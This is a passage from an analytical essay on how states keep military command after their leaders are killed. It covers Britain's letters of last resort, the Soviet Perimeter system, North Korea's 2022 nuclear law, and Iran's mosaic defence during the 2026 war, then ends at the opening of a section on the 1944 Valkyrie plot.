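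An enemy can work this out too, and may conclude that most prime ministers would choose restraint. Denis Healey, a former defence secretary, encouraged that conclusion when he said in the programme *The Human Button* that he would not have retaliated even if a Soviet attack had destroyed Britain. The American Prospect (2008) said the most interesting parts of the programme raised doubts about whether anyone in the chain of command would fire. Secrecy can keep an enemy uncertain about retaliation, but it can't control how likely the enemy thinks it is.

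A second weakness is that the order may be months or years old. The War Zone raises the question of how a captain ordered to retaliate would know whom to strike. The prime minister could not have known who would attack, and the captain might have lost contact before anyone found out. An order written in advance could lead to strikes on a country that had no part in the attack, as the old American plan to strike both the Soviet Union and China could have. Placing the submarine under an ally's command would help, because the ally might know who was responsible, but the captain would then have to make sure he was really talking to the ally.

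Thin Pinstriped Line argues that the letters are much less important than their fame suggests. British intelligence judged in the 1960s that a surprise attack was unlikely and that a war would probably grow out of a crisis. A crisis would give the government time to appoint deputies and disperse ministers. An enemy would then have to kill them all before any submarine captain would open the letter.

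This is convincing for an attack that follows weeks of tension. But under the 1983 plans the deputies took up their posts only when tension was rising, and one of them would have gone to Northwood, close enough to London for the same attack to destroy both. If an attack had come without warning, there might have been no other layers in place. According to the brief, such an attack was hard to provide for, but if Britain made no provision and the Soviet Union found out, the deterrent might not be credible "in all circumstances".

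The letters protect only against the destruction of the government. If an enemy captured the prime minister or issued orders in his name, British broadcasts would continue, and the captain would have no reason to open the safe.

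## The Soviet Perimeter system and automatic retaliation

The Soviet Union built Perimeter to send launch orders to its surviving missiles after an attack had killed the leaders in Moscow. Most of its strategic warheads were on land-based missiles, which an enemy could find and attack, whereas Britain hides its missiles at sea, where a submarine captain can take his time before deciding that his government is gone. Perimeter is widely known as the Dead Hand, though some of the people involved used that name only for a fully automatic version that needed nobody to give the final order.

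### Minutes to decide

A 2007 article in Slate cited a fear that missiles from American submarines might destroy Moscow in 13 minutes. The Pershing II, which the United States began to deploy in West Germany in late 1983, would have needed six, according to Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, a student essay based largely on David Hoffman's 2009 book *The Dead Hand*. In *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), Vitalii Kataev, who worked in the Communist Party's defence department, said the Pershings could only be meant for the leadership, because they could not reach most Soviet missiles. But the Pershings can't have been the original reason for Perimeter, since work on it began in 1974.

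Early warning helped Soviet leaders less than it helped American ones. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) explains that the Soviet Union had no radars far beyond its borders and that its later satellites added little time for a decision. Planners had to assume that the first warheads might land before anyone had decided how to respond.

The leaders themselves were another weakness. In a 1972 exercise, officers asked Leonid Brezhnev to press a launch button. A general who was there recalled that Brezhnev "trembled" and asked whether it was definitely an exercise, according to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009). Three Soviet leaders died in office between November 1982 and March 1985, and the last of them, Konstantin Chernenko, was in hospital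 for much of his time in power.

Soviet witnesses disagree about how close they thought war was. In a 1981 speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), KGB head Yuri Andropov said the agency's main objective was now not to miss American preparations for a nuclear strike. Kataev remembered the early 1980s as a "pre-wartime period" in which the Central Committee kept someone on duty every night. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, then one of the most senior officers on the General Staff (the armed forces' headquarters), told Hines and colleagues that no one had considered war imminent. He added that the General Staff and the KGB shared few secrets, which may explain why the accounts differ.

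### From an alarm to a launch

In peacetime, Soviet missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. The sequence that would have enabled them to do so is known mainly from Podvig's work, Blair's interviews with Soviet designers and operators, and the accounts that Valery Yarynich, a colonel responsible for making Perimeter work, later gave to Hoffman and others.

1. *Activation.* When the early-warning system raised an alarm, the General Staff's duty officer would connect the leaders in a conference call. It probably had to include the general secretary of the Communist Party, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would send a "preliminary command", which made it possible to transmit a launch order but did not launch anything.
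2. *Sensing.* Instruments would look for light, radiation, ground shock and a rise in air pressure, the signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. *Loss of contact.* If the leaders survived, they could order retaliation or decide against it. If they and the General Staff's central command post fell silent, the preliminary command allowed a reserve post to act.
4. *The bunker.* Three or four duty officers in a deep concrete sphere would check that they had advance permission, that contact was lost and that nuclear weapons had exploded. If all three conditions held, they could launch the command rockets.
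5. *Command rockets.* These would take off from heavily protected silos and broadcast launch codes as they flew over the missile fields. The surviving missiles would then fire without any action by their own crews.

Like a British submarine captain, the officers in the bunker would have had to interpret silence, but they would also have had sensor readings. Gennady Khromov, who worked for the Soviet commission on military industry, told Podvig that the designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. They took negative control seriously, but a design target doesn't show that they achieved it.

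The last step, in which command rockets sent launch orders straight to the missiles, removed many opportunities for someone to refuse. In exercises, Soviet officers who received a launch order often called headquarters to check it, according to Beudot's summary of Hoffman. Perimeter's planners saw these calls as a source of delay, but they were also a safeguard, which the command rockets bypassed.

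Accounts differ on where the bunker was. A 2009 account in Daily Kos put it in a small town outside Moscow, which roughly fits Blair's description of a radio bunker 40 miles south of the city. Beudot put it under the Ural Mountains. Slate quoted Blair as writing in 2003 that the Urals command post, inside Kosvinsky mountain, had come into use only recently, so Beudot may have placed the 1985 system at a site that came into use later.

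### The test of 13 November 1984

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles fired 40 minutes apart in what looked like an ordinary test. In the New York Times article *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) reconstructed what had happened from his interviews and said that American officials had corroborated key details.

The General Staff began the exercise from a simulated war room in Leningrad. It sent what Blair called a "fail deadly" message to a radio station in the Moscow military district. The term means that the loss of the command system leads to retaliation instead of inaction. The message contained part of the codes that unlocked the missiles, so the station could act without further help from the General Staff.

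The station then sent a launch order to an SS-20 missile at the Kapustin Yar test site. This missile carried a radio transmitter instead of a warhead. In flight, it relayed the order to an SS-18, a much larger missile in Kazakhstan, which launched from its silo and flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula, on the Pacific coast.

The test showed that one missile could transmit a launch order to another over a great distance, but it could not show whether the sensors would detect a nuclear attack. Blair did not say whether a person or a machine at the radio station had started the final sequence.

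Sources differ on whether the system entered service in 1984 or 1985. Blair gave 1984 in his 2003 article, while a book review quoted by Slate gave January 1985 and a West Hawaii Today column about Yarynich (2012) gave 1985. The later date seems more likely because the test came only seven weeks before the end of 1984, though Blair may have counted the system as operational once the test had succeeded.

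### How automatic it was

The people best placed to know have contradicted one another, and Blair's own description changed.

| Source | Role | Account of the final step |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin, 1992 | Former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces | Sensors would trigger the launch, with no need for anyone to push a button |
| Surikov, 1993 | Designer of the sensor trigger | The military rejected the automatic trigger, and it "was never realized" |
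| Blair, 1993 | American analyst | A small team would carry out "certain mechanical procedures", and everything else was automatic |
| Blair, 2003 | The same | "Semi-automatic": one person would receive the authority and the means to launch |
| Yarynich, in Hoffman's book, 2009 | Soviet colonel who worked on the system | Officers in the bunker would decide and might refuse |
| Podvig, 2025 | Researcher on Russian nuclear forces | The system never operated in automatic mode, but how much freedom the officers had is unknown |

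Viktor Surikov gave the most detailed account of the automatic version. He told Hines and colleagues that he and his staff had designed a trigger that would launch the command rockets when light, ground shock and radiation indicated an attack and the leaders were dead or out of contact. The director of his institute and the party secretary responsible for military industry approved the design. Akhromeev then rejected it on the advice of Varfolomei Korobushin, a general he trusted. The interviewer thought the rejection came after Akhromeev became chief of the General Staff in September 1984. If so, the automatic trigger was still under discussion shortly before Perimeter entered service, or later.

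Surikov did not explain Akhromeev's reasons. According to the Daily Kos account, which closely matches Hoffman's, the Soviet authorities drew up plans for a system without the men in the bunker but dropped the plans as too risky. Podvig cites Soviet documents showing that an automatic mode lacked support among the leaders.

Korobushin told Hines and colleagues that the Dead Hand existed and needed nobody to operate it, yet Surikov named him as the man who had advised against building its trigger. Korobushin may have been describing the sensors and rockets, which did exist, and leaving out the officers between them. He also had a reason to exaggerate, since he brought up the system to prove to an American that a strike on the Soviet leadership would have been "futile". A misunderstanding is also possible, because the interviewers worked from notes in both cases.

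Blair's 1993 description already included people in the bunker, but as operators of a machine. In 2003 he described someone with the authority to launch. Both descriptions could fit the same system if officers had to press the button and had orders to do so once three conditions were met.

The evidence as a whole suggests that Perimeter was only partly automatic. People had to activate it in a crisis, after which instruments detected the explosions. Other people almost certainly had to launch the command rockets, and machines then carried the order from the rockets to the missiles. Even Korobushin, who described the most automatic version, said the system was normally off, so an earthquake in peacetime could not have triggered it.

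It is much less certain that the officers in the bunker would have acted as a check. Yarynich called them a "last layer of sanity" and thought they might see no point in firing if half the world was already in ruins. Hoffman expected a well-drilled crew to fire. The person in charge might be a minister sent there during the crisis or, according to Thompson's Wired article (quoted by Gizmodo), a 25-year-old fresh out of a military academy. The crew could not check with headquarters, as officers had done in exercises, because it had authority to fire only if headquarters was silent.

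### Whether Perimeter made leaders more patient

Yarynich defended the system by arguing, as supporters of American pre-delegation do, that leaders can wait if retaliation doesn't depend on their survival. Thompson (2009) explained in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* that a leader who had activated Perimeter could turn it off again if the radar had only picked up a flock of geese. Yarynich told him that the Soviet Union had built the system "to avoid a tragic mistake".

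Invented numbers show how this might work. Suppose a leader thinks that leaving a real attack unanswered would be exactly as bad as starting a war by mistake, and that a launch now would certainly succeed. Let *p* be the chance that the attack is real, and *r* the chance that his forces could still retaliate if he waited. Launching at once is the better choice if *p*(1 − *r*) is greater than 1 − *p*. If *r* is 20%, this is true whenever *p* exceeds about 56%. If Perimeter raises *r* to 90%, *p* has to exceed about 91%. If he thought an alarm was 70% likely to be real, he would launch if he didn't have Perimeter but wait if he did.

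This argument assumes that Soviet leaders would otherwise have launched on warning, but Khromov denied that. In handwritten notes published by Podvig's Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019), Khromov wrote that an order to retaliate could go out only after the first nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Podvig concludes that nobody would have launched anything in response to an early-warning alarm alone, including the false alarm of September 1983.

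Other insiders described a more dangerous posture. Korobushin said his main objective had been a system that could launch as soon as it detected enemy launches. An order from Moscow took 13 seconds to reach every launch site. Surikov said the basic Soviet plan was to strike first, because knowledgeable leaders doubted that their missiles and communications could survive an attack well enough to retaliate.

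Khromov's and Korobushin's accounts can both be true, because a force may be able to launch on warning while its rules tell it to wait. Surikov's account is harder to reconcile with Khromov's, but he described the doubt that Perimeter was meant to remove. A modest form of Yarynich's claim is therefore plausible. Perimeter probably did not replace a policy of launching on warning, as Beudot wrote, but it made a policy of waiting easier to trust. Even this modest claim has not been tested in any known crisis, since the 1983 alarm came before the system entered service.

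Leaders could wait safely only if they had given the preliminary command, which carried its own risk. Podvig notes that they could give it fairly readily because it launched nothing. But it also gave the bunker crew conditional authority to start a nuclear war. An accidental explosion near Moscow, like the one McNamara feared in the American case, could then have met the other two conditions at once. So could false sensor data combined with a communications failure.

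### A deterrent that nobody had heard of

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine but fails to tell anyone in time. The title character, an American scientist, points out that a secret machine can't deter. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) applied the same objection to Perimeter when Thompson's article appeared. Yuli Kvitsinsky, who had been the chief Soviet arms negotiator, said even he had never been told about Perimeter. James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, told Thompson he hoped the Soviets had been "more sensible than that".

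Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, another of Thompson's sources, answered that the system was meant to restrain the Soviet side. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* quotes Zheleznyakov as saying that its purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists" by assuring them that revenge would follow whatever happened. Only Soviet leaders and commanders had to know about the system for this to work. Soviet officials also feared that the Americans would find a way to disable it if they learned of it.

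This answers the objection only in part, because a secret Perimeter could reassure Soviet commanders but could not deter an American attack. Britain's letters avoid this problem because their existence is public, even though their contents are secret. According to the documents Podvig cites, Soviet officials discussed a compromise in the 1980s, in which they would switch on the automatic mode in a period of threat and tell the enemy they had done so.

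American officials might not have believed such a warning. They were sceptical when the Soviet Union promised in 1982 never to use nuclear weapons first. A warning during a crisis could also have looked like preparation for war.

### Perimeter in Russia today

Perimeter probably still exists in some form. Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was spending heavily to modernise it. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, told the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda in December 2011 that the system existed and was on combat duty. That is the clearest official statement, but it is old, and Karakaev had an interest in making his forces sound ready. Thompson quoted Podvig's view that Perimeter had become "just another cog in the machine".

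Russia's published nuclear doctrine now mentions launching on warning. The 2020 version reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if Russia had reliable data that ballistic missiles were heading for it or its allies, and the 2024 version extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other weapons. If Russia meant to launch on warning, it would need Perimeter less. Podvig doubts that practice has changed much, because the geography that limited Soviet warning time is the same, and he suggests that the wording may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain.

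The system returned to the news in the summer of 2025, after Donald Trump shortened his deadline for Russia to end its war in Ukraine. On 28 July Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, called each new ultimatum "a threat and a step toward war", according to RFE/RL. Trump told him to watch his words. On 31 July Medvedev advised Trump to think about how dangerous a "dead hand" could be, "even one that doesn't exist in nature", as translated in TASS's *Medvedev reminds Trump about dangers of ‘walking dead’* (2025). The next day Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions", according to Axios' *Trump orders nuclear submarines closer to Russia* (2025).

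Medvedev's remark is poor evidence that Perimeter works. The TASS translation, taken literally, denies that a dead hand exists, while DW translated the same phrase as "the fabled 'Dead Hand'". He was answering an insult about Russia's "dead economy" with a joke about films about the walking dead. The exchange does show that a system the Soviet Union kept secret is now useful to Russia as a public threat.

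### North Korea's law of 2022

North Korea made its threat public from the start. A law its parliament passed in September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the country's nuclear weapons and provides that if an enemy attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately". The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* describes this as a response to joint exercises in which South Korea and the United States had simulated killing the North Korean leadership. According to We Are The Mighty, the strike would follow a plan "decided in advance" and hit targets including the place the attack came from and the enemy's command.

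The word "automatically" may describe an order to officers more than a machine. Ankit Panda, an expert on North Korea's weapons, said the wording might mean that a senior official would authorise the strike if Kim died, according to The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*. The published clause does not mention sensors or command rockets. In September 2023 North Korea wrote its policy of building up its nuclear forces into the constitution, raising the policy's legal standing without explaining how an automatic strike would work.

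The always/never dilemma is sharper for Kim than it was for the Soviet leaders, because he has reason to fear anyone else who can launch. A public law may give him some deterrence without resolving the dilemma, because his enemies can't tell whether he has given anyone the means to carry out the law.

The North Korean condition for retaliation is also much easier to meet than the Soviet one. Perimeter required nuclear explosions and the loss of the leadership, whereas the North Korean clause requires only that an attack put the command system "in danger". APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* warns that this greatly increases the risk of nuclear use through accident or miscalculation. A conventional missile strike on a communications centre might meet the North Korean condition, as might a raid like the one that seized Maduro.

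## Iran in 2026: provincial commands after the leadership was killed

Unlike Perimeter and Britain's letters of last resort, Iran's arrangements for fighting on without its leaders have been tested by a real attack, though they cover only conventional forces. On 28 February 2026, Israeli and American air strikes killed much of the high command and the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, who had the final say on all matters of state. Within hours, Iranian missiles and drones were hitting targets across the region. Iran's foreign minister credited "mosaic defence", a plan from 2005 that lets local commanders keep fighting when they lose contact with the capital.

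### A plan for an American invasion

The plan came from the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, an elite force that protects Iran's clerical government and exists alongside the regular army. After American troops overthrew Saddam Hussein in 2003, Iran saw a similar invasion as its main threat, according to the Middle East Institute. *Iran's Military Doctrine* (Connell, c. 2010) explains that the Guards studied American operations in Iraq, Afghanistan and the Balkans, and wanted a command structure that an enemy could not easily break. CAPSS (2026), an Indian research institute, adds that the plan drew on lessons from Iran's war with Iraq in the 1980s.

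Its lead author was Mohammad Ali Jafari, then head of the Guards' strategy centre. He took command of the Guards in 2007. In the summer of 2008, he and his deputy named 31 new commands and appointed their chiefs. Connell counted one for the city of Tehran and one for each of the 30 provinces Iran then had. If the Americans invaded, the regular army would meet them first. The Guards and the Basij, their volunteer militia, would then ambush supply lines in the mountains and fight in the cities, where aircraft and tanks are less useful.

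Ali Alfoneh, a specialist on the Guards, doubted that the reform had changed much. In Critical Threats' *What Do Structural Changes in the Revolutionary Guards Mean?* (2009), he noted that many commanders had stayed in the same province with units that had little more than a new name. He thought the reform would protect the Guards against decapitation, but also that it prepared them to put down riots, since Jafari had said their main job for the time being was to counter internal threats. The supreme leader's office put a representative in every unit to watch it on his behalf. This safeguard against disloyal commanders required a leader to whom the representatives could report.

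Iran's standing instructions are secret, so it is hard to say exactly what a provincial commander could decide alone. Farzin Nadimi, a defence specialist, said in RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses* that commanders cut off from Tehran "have the ability and power to make decisions". He described a system for defending a province against invaders. Business Today's *31 autonomous war units* (2026) went further, citing Iranian security messaging and regional analysts to report that provincial commanders could launch missiles, drones and raids without approval.

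Provincial generals could more plausibly have ordered raids than long-range missile launches. The Guards have a separate aerospace force with its own national commander, and it operates the missile bases. The crews who fired at Israel and the Gulf may therefore have followed advance orders from their own service rather than a provincial general's decisions.

### The first week

The strikes on 28 February killed Khamenei, the defence minister, the chief of staff and the commander of the Guards, according to The National's *Iran's 'mosaic defence'*. The raid on Venezuela eight weeks earlier had left everyone below the president in place.

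Abbas Araghchi, the foreign minister, said that Iran had soon replaced the commanders it lost and had begun to retaliate "in less than 12 hours". He seems to have meant the war of June 2025, because he added that this time the response came "even faster". Middle East Forum, which is hostile to Iran, also reported in *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* (2026) that Iran attacked the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Qatar and Kuwait within hours.

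Iran fired at Israel, at American military and diplomatic sites, and at oil and gas facilities in the Gulf. RFE/RL called the barrages unprecedented. Only the armies involved could give precise launch figures, and all had reasons to exaggerate or understate them. Seven days into the war, Iranian attacks were still setting off sirens in Bahrain and disrupting flights in Dubai. Officials had by then counted at least 1,230 dead in Iran and 11 in Israel, and six American troops had died, according to OPB's *Iran's president apologizes for strikes on neighbors as strikes pound their cities* (2026).

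Colin Clarke, who runs a security think tank in New York, told RFE/RL that scattered units would be harder to find and destroy but also "less impactful because they won't achieve critical mass". Iran's allies abroad were just as loosely organised. A source close to Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia, told The National that the allies had no central command room and acted on a "shared understanding". Hezbollah went to war with Israel at once, while the Houthis in Yemen stayed out during the first days.

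The Jerusalem Post reported that drones hit the port of Duqm in Oman on 1 March and injured one person. Oman had just been mediating between Iran and the United States. Araghchi told Al Jazeera that the attack "was not our choice". Arab Times' *Iran's military units are acting independently* (2026) quotes him as saying that military units were "independent and somehow isolated" and were acting on general instructions given in advance. He also said the government had told the armed forces to be careful about their targets, so he was not describing a complete loss of contact.

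On 4 March Turkey, a NATO member, said it had intercepted an Iranian ballistic missile in its border region. The next day Azerbaijan accused Iran of firing drones at an airport. The head of Iran's armed forces denied both claims. Experts told RFE/RL that decentralised command in wartime makes uncoordinated strikes and navigation errors more likely. Connell had warned about sixteen years earlier that the Guards' reform could have "unintended consequences in terms of escalation", especially in the Persian Gulf.

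### The president's apology

Within a day, a council of three legally took over Khamenei's powers until the Assembly of Experts, a body of 88 clerics, could choose a new supreme leader. Its members were President Masoud Pezeshkian, judiciary head Gholam Hossein Mohseni-Ejei and a senior cleric. But the Guards had answered only to Khamenei, and it was unclear whether they would take orders from the council.

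On 7 March Pezeshkian apologised to Iran's neighbours in a video that seemed hurriedly recorded. He said the armed forces had lost their commanders and had "acted on their own authority", in a translation quoted by The New Arab's *Iran's Pezeshkian backtracks on apology after conservative backlash* (2026). The Kenyan newspaper The Star (2026) reported that he suggested they had been following "fire at will" instructions. He said they should no longer attack neighbouring countries unless those countries attacked Iran.

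Iran kept striking the Gulf that day and into the night, hitting desalination plants, airports and government buildings. Hardliners in Tehran called the apology weak. On 8 March Pezeshkian told state television that the enemy had misinterpreted him and that Iran "is forced to respond to attacks".

A missile fired on the evening of 7 March doesn't show that anybody disobeyed the council if the council itself was divided. Mohseni-Ejei, who sat on it with the president, wanted the strikes to continue and wrote that "intense attacks on these targets will continue" (Gambrell, Mednick and Magdy, 2026, *Iran sends conflicting signals on war*). The speaker of parliament, a former Guards general, said that Iran's defence policy followed the late leader's guidance. Without these statements, the president seems unable to stop forces that no longer needed orders, which is how the Associated Press first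 reported it.

Middle East Forum rejected Pezeshkian's account because attacks on four Gulf states within hours suggested a planned operation. The first salvo probably was planned, but that doesn't refute the claim that units acted without new orders, because they could have been following standing instructions. For example, a crew that fired at a base in Bahrain because its sealed orders listed that base would have been carrying out a plan while acting independently.

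Iranian officials also had reason to tell Gulf governments that isolated units had chosen the targets, and to tell the Iranian public that the leadership had. The strike on Oman is the most likely case of a real loss of control, since Iran had nothing obvious to gain from hitting its own mediator. But Araghchi would have wanted to disown the strike for the same reason, even if someone in Tehran had approved it.

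### A leader nobody has seen

The Assembly chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba on 8 March, after eight days without a supreme leader. The strike that killed his father had also injured him. Araghchi said in July that he had never met the new leader and that a committee of six had led the nuclear talks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran FM reveals security committee led nuclear talks*. A photograph in Sharifi's *Iran's Khamenei Rebuilds A Command Structure Gutted By War* shows a large, probably AI-generated image of Mojtaba Khamenei at a ceremony in Qom that month. He was still out of public view in November.

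Officials obey orders issued in the leader's name, but outsiders can't tell how many of them he writes. Al-Monitor's *'More confrontational'* (2026) described his health and influence as uncertain. The leadership has an obvious reason to hide him, because Israel had already killed his father and, on 17 March, the country's top security official, Ali Larijani. But even his foreign minister has not met him, and a hidden leader is easier to impersonate and easier for the people around him to control.

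The high command took longer to rebuild. On 9 August, more than five months after the first strikes, former Guards commander Mohsen Rezaei became secretary of the Supreme National Security Council. The next day Khamenei formally filled six senior military posts. Behrang (2026) pointed out in an opinion piece, *Iran's new command structure is built for the long haul*, that some of these decrees only confirmed existing arrangements. Ahmad Vahidi had already appeared in public as commander of the Guards, and Ali Azmaei as commander of their navy. Other appointments filled posts that the strikes had left vacant.

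In *Iran's new military command and strategic shift toward offensive deterrence* (2026), the state broadcaster Press TV listed "unified command" among the aims of the appointments. Iran's leaders had credited devolved command with saving the country, but they were now strengthening the centre again. Outside analysts, including Sleiman (2026) in *The Militant Republic of Iran*, described most of the appointees as hardliners.

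Talks hosted by Pakistan in the spring ended without an agreement. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum on 18 June, but it expired in August without settling the conflict. Iran then set seven conditions for further talks but has not published them in full, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *L'Iran dit n'avoir « plus rien à discuter » avec les États-Unis* (2026). In late November an American naval blockade was still in force, and Donald Trump said he was leaning towards another major campaign after the start of 2027, according to Israel National News' *Iranian Parliament Speaker*.

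### Why Iran could keep fighting

At least four things could explain why the killings did not silence Iran's forces, and they are not mutually exclusive.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower commanders already had authority to fire | Araghchi and Pezeshkian both said so | Both were trying to excuse attacks on neighbours |
| Replacements took over quickly | Araghchi said so, and Vahidi led the Guards long before his formal appointment | Firing began within hours, which left replacements little time to take charge |
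| Central staffs survived | Iran fired on several fronts in a coordinated way, and central agencies kept importing parts | Pezeshkian described forces without commanders |
| Iran had already dispersed its weapons | Launchers survived days of heavy bombing | A launcher is useless unless its crew has orders or permission to fire |

Small Wars Journal (2026) gives mosaic defence most of the credit for Iran's ability to sustain coordinated fire after it lost Khamenei and members of the general staff. But coordination is hard to attribute to commanders who were acting alone. Sascha Bruchmann, an analyst at the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, drew nearly the opposite conclusion, telling RFE/RL that the same barrages implied the command-and-control system was "still functioning, at least for now".

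Iran's experience in 2025 doesn't settle the question either. If Araghchi was right, Iran recovered in under 12 hours that year by replacing its dead commanders. The provincial commands had existed since 2008, so they were in place in both wars. Iran may have responded faster in 2026 because units had more freedom to act, or only because it was better prepared after losing commanders eight months earlier.

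The evidence is clearer about how Iran kept fighting for months. *How Iran's hidden web of military agencies is slipping hardware* (2026), a Reuters investigation published in The Times of Israel, examines how the Guards could restock while firing missiles and drones "in their thousands". It found more than 5,000 secret agencies, all registered at the defence ministry's address in Tehran, that had imported at least $2 billion in equipment since January 2025. A single agency brought in huge quantities of rocket propellant, explosives and weapons components in the 18 months to June 2026. An isolated provincial command could not have organised imports on this scale.

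Most likely, advance orders and dispersed weapons kept Iran firing in the first day or two, and replacement commanders and central institutions then took over. The 31 provincial commands may have contributed least, because Jafari designed them to wear down an invading army, and the United States and Israel fought mainly from the air and at sea.

### Stopping forces that don't need orders

Under Eisenhower's instructions, a commander lost his emergency authority as soon as he could reach the president. It is not publicly known whether Iran's instructions contain a similar rule. Pezeshkian said on 7 March that the council had been in touch with the armed forces, but the attacks continued.

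To stop a unit that is acting on standing instructions, the centre has to reach it, convince it that the new order is genuine, and send the order from someone the unit is willing to obey. In March all three conditions were in doubt. The foreign minister himself said that some units were isolated, and the man the Guards obeyed was dead. Trump was publicly promising immunity to Iranian forces that laid down their arms, and Clarke suspected that the United States and Israel were also running psychological operations. A commander who had learned to ignore the enemy's calls to stop shooting had reason to distrust a similar message from Tehran.

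Having more commands raises the risk that one will keep firing after a ceasefire, much as it raises the risk of unauthorised nuclear use. If each of 31 commands independently had a 98% chance of obeying a ceasefire (an invented figure), there would be a 47% chance that at least one kept firing. The other side can't easily tell whether a late missile is a mistake, a mutiny or a deception. Trump treated Pezeshkian's apology as a sign that Iran was backing down, and threatened to hit it "very hard" the same day. Pezeshkian had promised the Gulf states calm, but Iran was still bombing them.

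There is less sign of the problem later in the year. In November, La Nouvelle Tribune and Israel National News reported disputes over the blockade, sanctions, frozen funds and who had abandoned the June memorandum, but no complaints from either side about provincial commanders who would not stop. By the time of the memorandum the Guards had a known commander again, so Washington was dealing with a central leadership that could probably enforce its own orders. The lack of reported complaints is weak evidence, however, because a government has strong reason to hide that its forces are ignoring it.

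Devolved command therefore probably made a ceasefire harder to enforce in the first weeks, when the instructions were in force and nobody had clearly replaced Khamenei. The council's divisions may have been at least as big an obstacle, because the leadership had to want a ceasefire before it would order one.

### What studies of other killings found

Iran is one case. Researchers have tried to measure the effects of removing leaders across many cases, but this is difficult because enemies don't choose their targets at random. Assassins may be more likely to target leaders whose countries are already in turmoil, so turmoil after a killing may have other causes.

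*Hit or Miss?*, a 2009 paper by the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, compared assassinations with attempts that narrowly failed, on the grounds that luck often decides between them. Hitler, for example, left a Munich beer hall in November 1939 thirteen minutes before a bomb exploded. The paper covered 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 succeeded. When the target was an autocrat, a transition to democracy was about 13 percentage points more likely after a successful attempt than after a failed one. Killing a democratic leader had no such effect. Assassinations also tended to intensify small conflicts already under way, and there was weaker evidence that they hastened the end of large wars.

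Studies of armed groups disagree more. Jenna Jordan's *When Heads Roll*, also from 2009, covered 298 cases between 1945 and 2004 in which a group lost a leader (coincidentally the same number as in Jones and Olken's study). She compared these groups with others that had kept their leaders and found that losing a leader did not make collapse more likely. Large, old and religious groups were especially resilient.

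Two studies from 2012 reached more favourable conclusions about decapitation. Patrick Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?* compared 118 successful and failed attempts on insurgent leaders across 90 campaigns. When an attempt succeeded, the government was more likely to win and to win sooner, and insurgent attacks tended to fall. Bryan Price's *Targeting Top Terrorists* followed 207 terrorist groups from 1970 to 2008 and found that those which lost a leader were more likely to end. The effect was strongest in a group's first year and had almost disappeared after about twenty years.

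The studies disagree partly because their methods differ. Governments may try hardest to kill the leaders of the strongest groups, which would make decapitation look useless in a comparison like Jordan's. Johnston largely avoids this problem by comparing successful attempts with failed ones. Price followed groups over their whole existence, whereas Jordan looked for a collapse soon after the leader's removal, so a slow decline would count as a success in Price's study and a failure in Jordan's.

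Iran's survival fits what Jordan and Price found about old organisations, since the Guards date from 1979 and are religious and very large. But their findings apply only partly to a state. A small clandestine group may depend on one person who knows its members, money and hiding places. A state has written laws of succession, tax revenue, deputies in every office and experienced staff, which should make it harder to destroy by killing its leaders. It also has a capital, bases and ministries that an enemy can find and bomb, which most armed groups lack.

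The studies also measured different outcomes. Armed groups can disband, but a state that loses its leaders usually goes on existing under someone else, so "collapse" is a poor measure of what an attacker achieved. Jones and Olken did study states, but most of the assassins in their data were individuals or small groups, whereas in Iran foreign air forces killed the ruler and his generals on the same morning and kept bombing for weeks. Jones and Olken also measured what kind of government followed, not whether the armed forces could still fire the next day. Iran had not become a democracy by late 2026. This is consistent with their estimate, because an increase of 13 percentage points in the chance of a transition to democracy would still leave most autocracies in place.

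## Berlin 1944, Moscow 1991 and Seoul 2024: when the centre's orders should not be obeyed

In March 2026 Iranian units fired without new orders, whereas soldiers in Berlin in 1944, Moscow in 1991 and Seoul in 2024 received new orders through official channels. But the orders in Berlin were based on a lie, those in Moscow came from men who had cut off their president, and those in Seoul came from a sitting president who was breaking the constitution. Succession laws and standing instructions are little help in such cases, because they are meant for when orders from the centre stop.

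### Berlin: an emergency plan turned into a coup

Valkyrie began as a plan to turn the Reserve Army, the German troops stationed at home, into combat units at short notice. The army's General Army Office drew it up in the winter of 1941–42 because the army was losing men so fast. *Coup by Teleprinter* (Jander, 2019) traces how opponents of the Nazi regime then adapted it. From 1942 Friedrich Olbricht, who headed the office, widened the plan to cover unrest inside Germany, such as a revolt by prisoners of war. In the summer of 1943 Henning von Tresckow added rapid reaction units, and the army issued the new version on 31 July. Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg then wrote the further orders that would make it a coup.

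The commanders of Germany's seventeen military districts had to report the strength and readiness of their Valkyrie units to Olbricht's staff every Friday, so loyal officers were telling the conspirators how many troops were available for the coup.

The conspirators planned to send their orders by teleprinter:

1. The Valkyrie order itself told units to be ready within six hours.
2. A first message announced that Hitler was dead, declared a state of emergency and gave the army control of the state.
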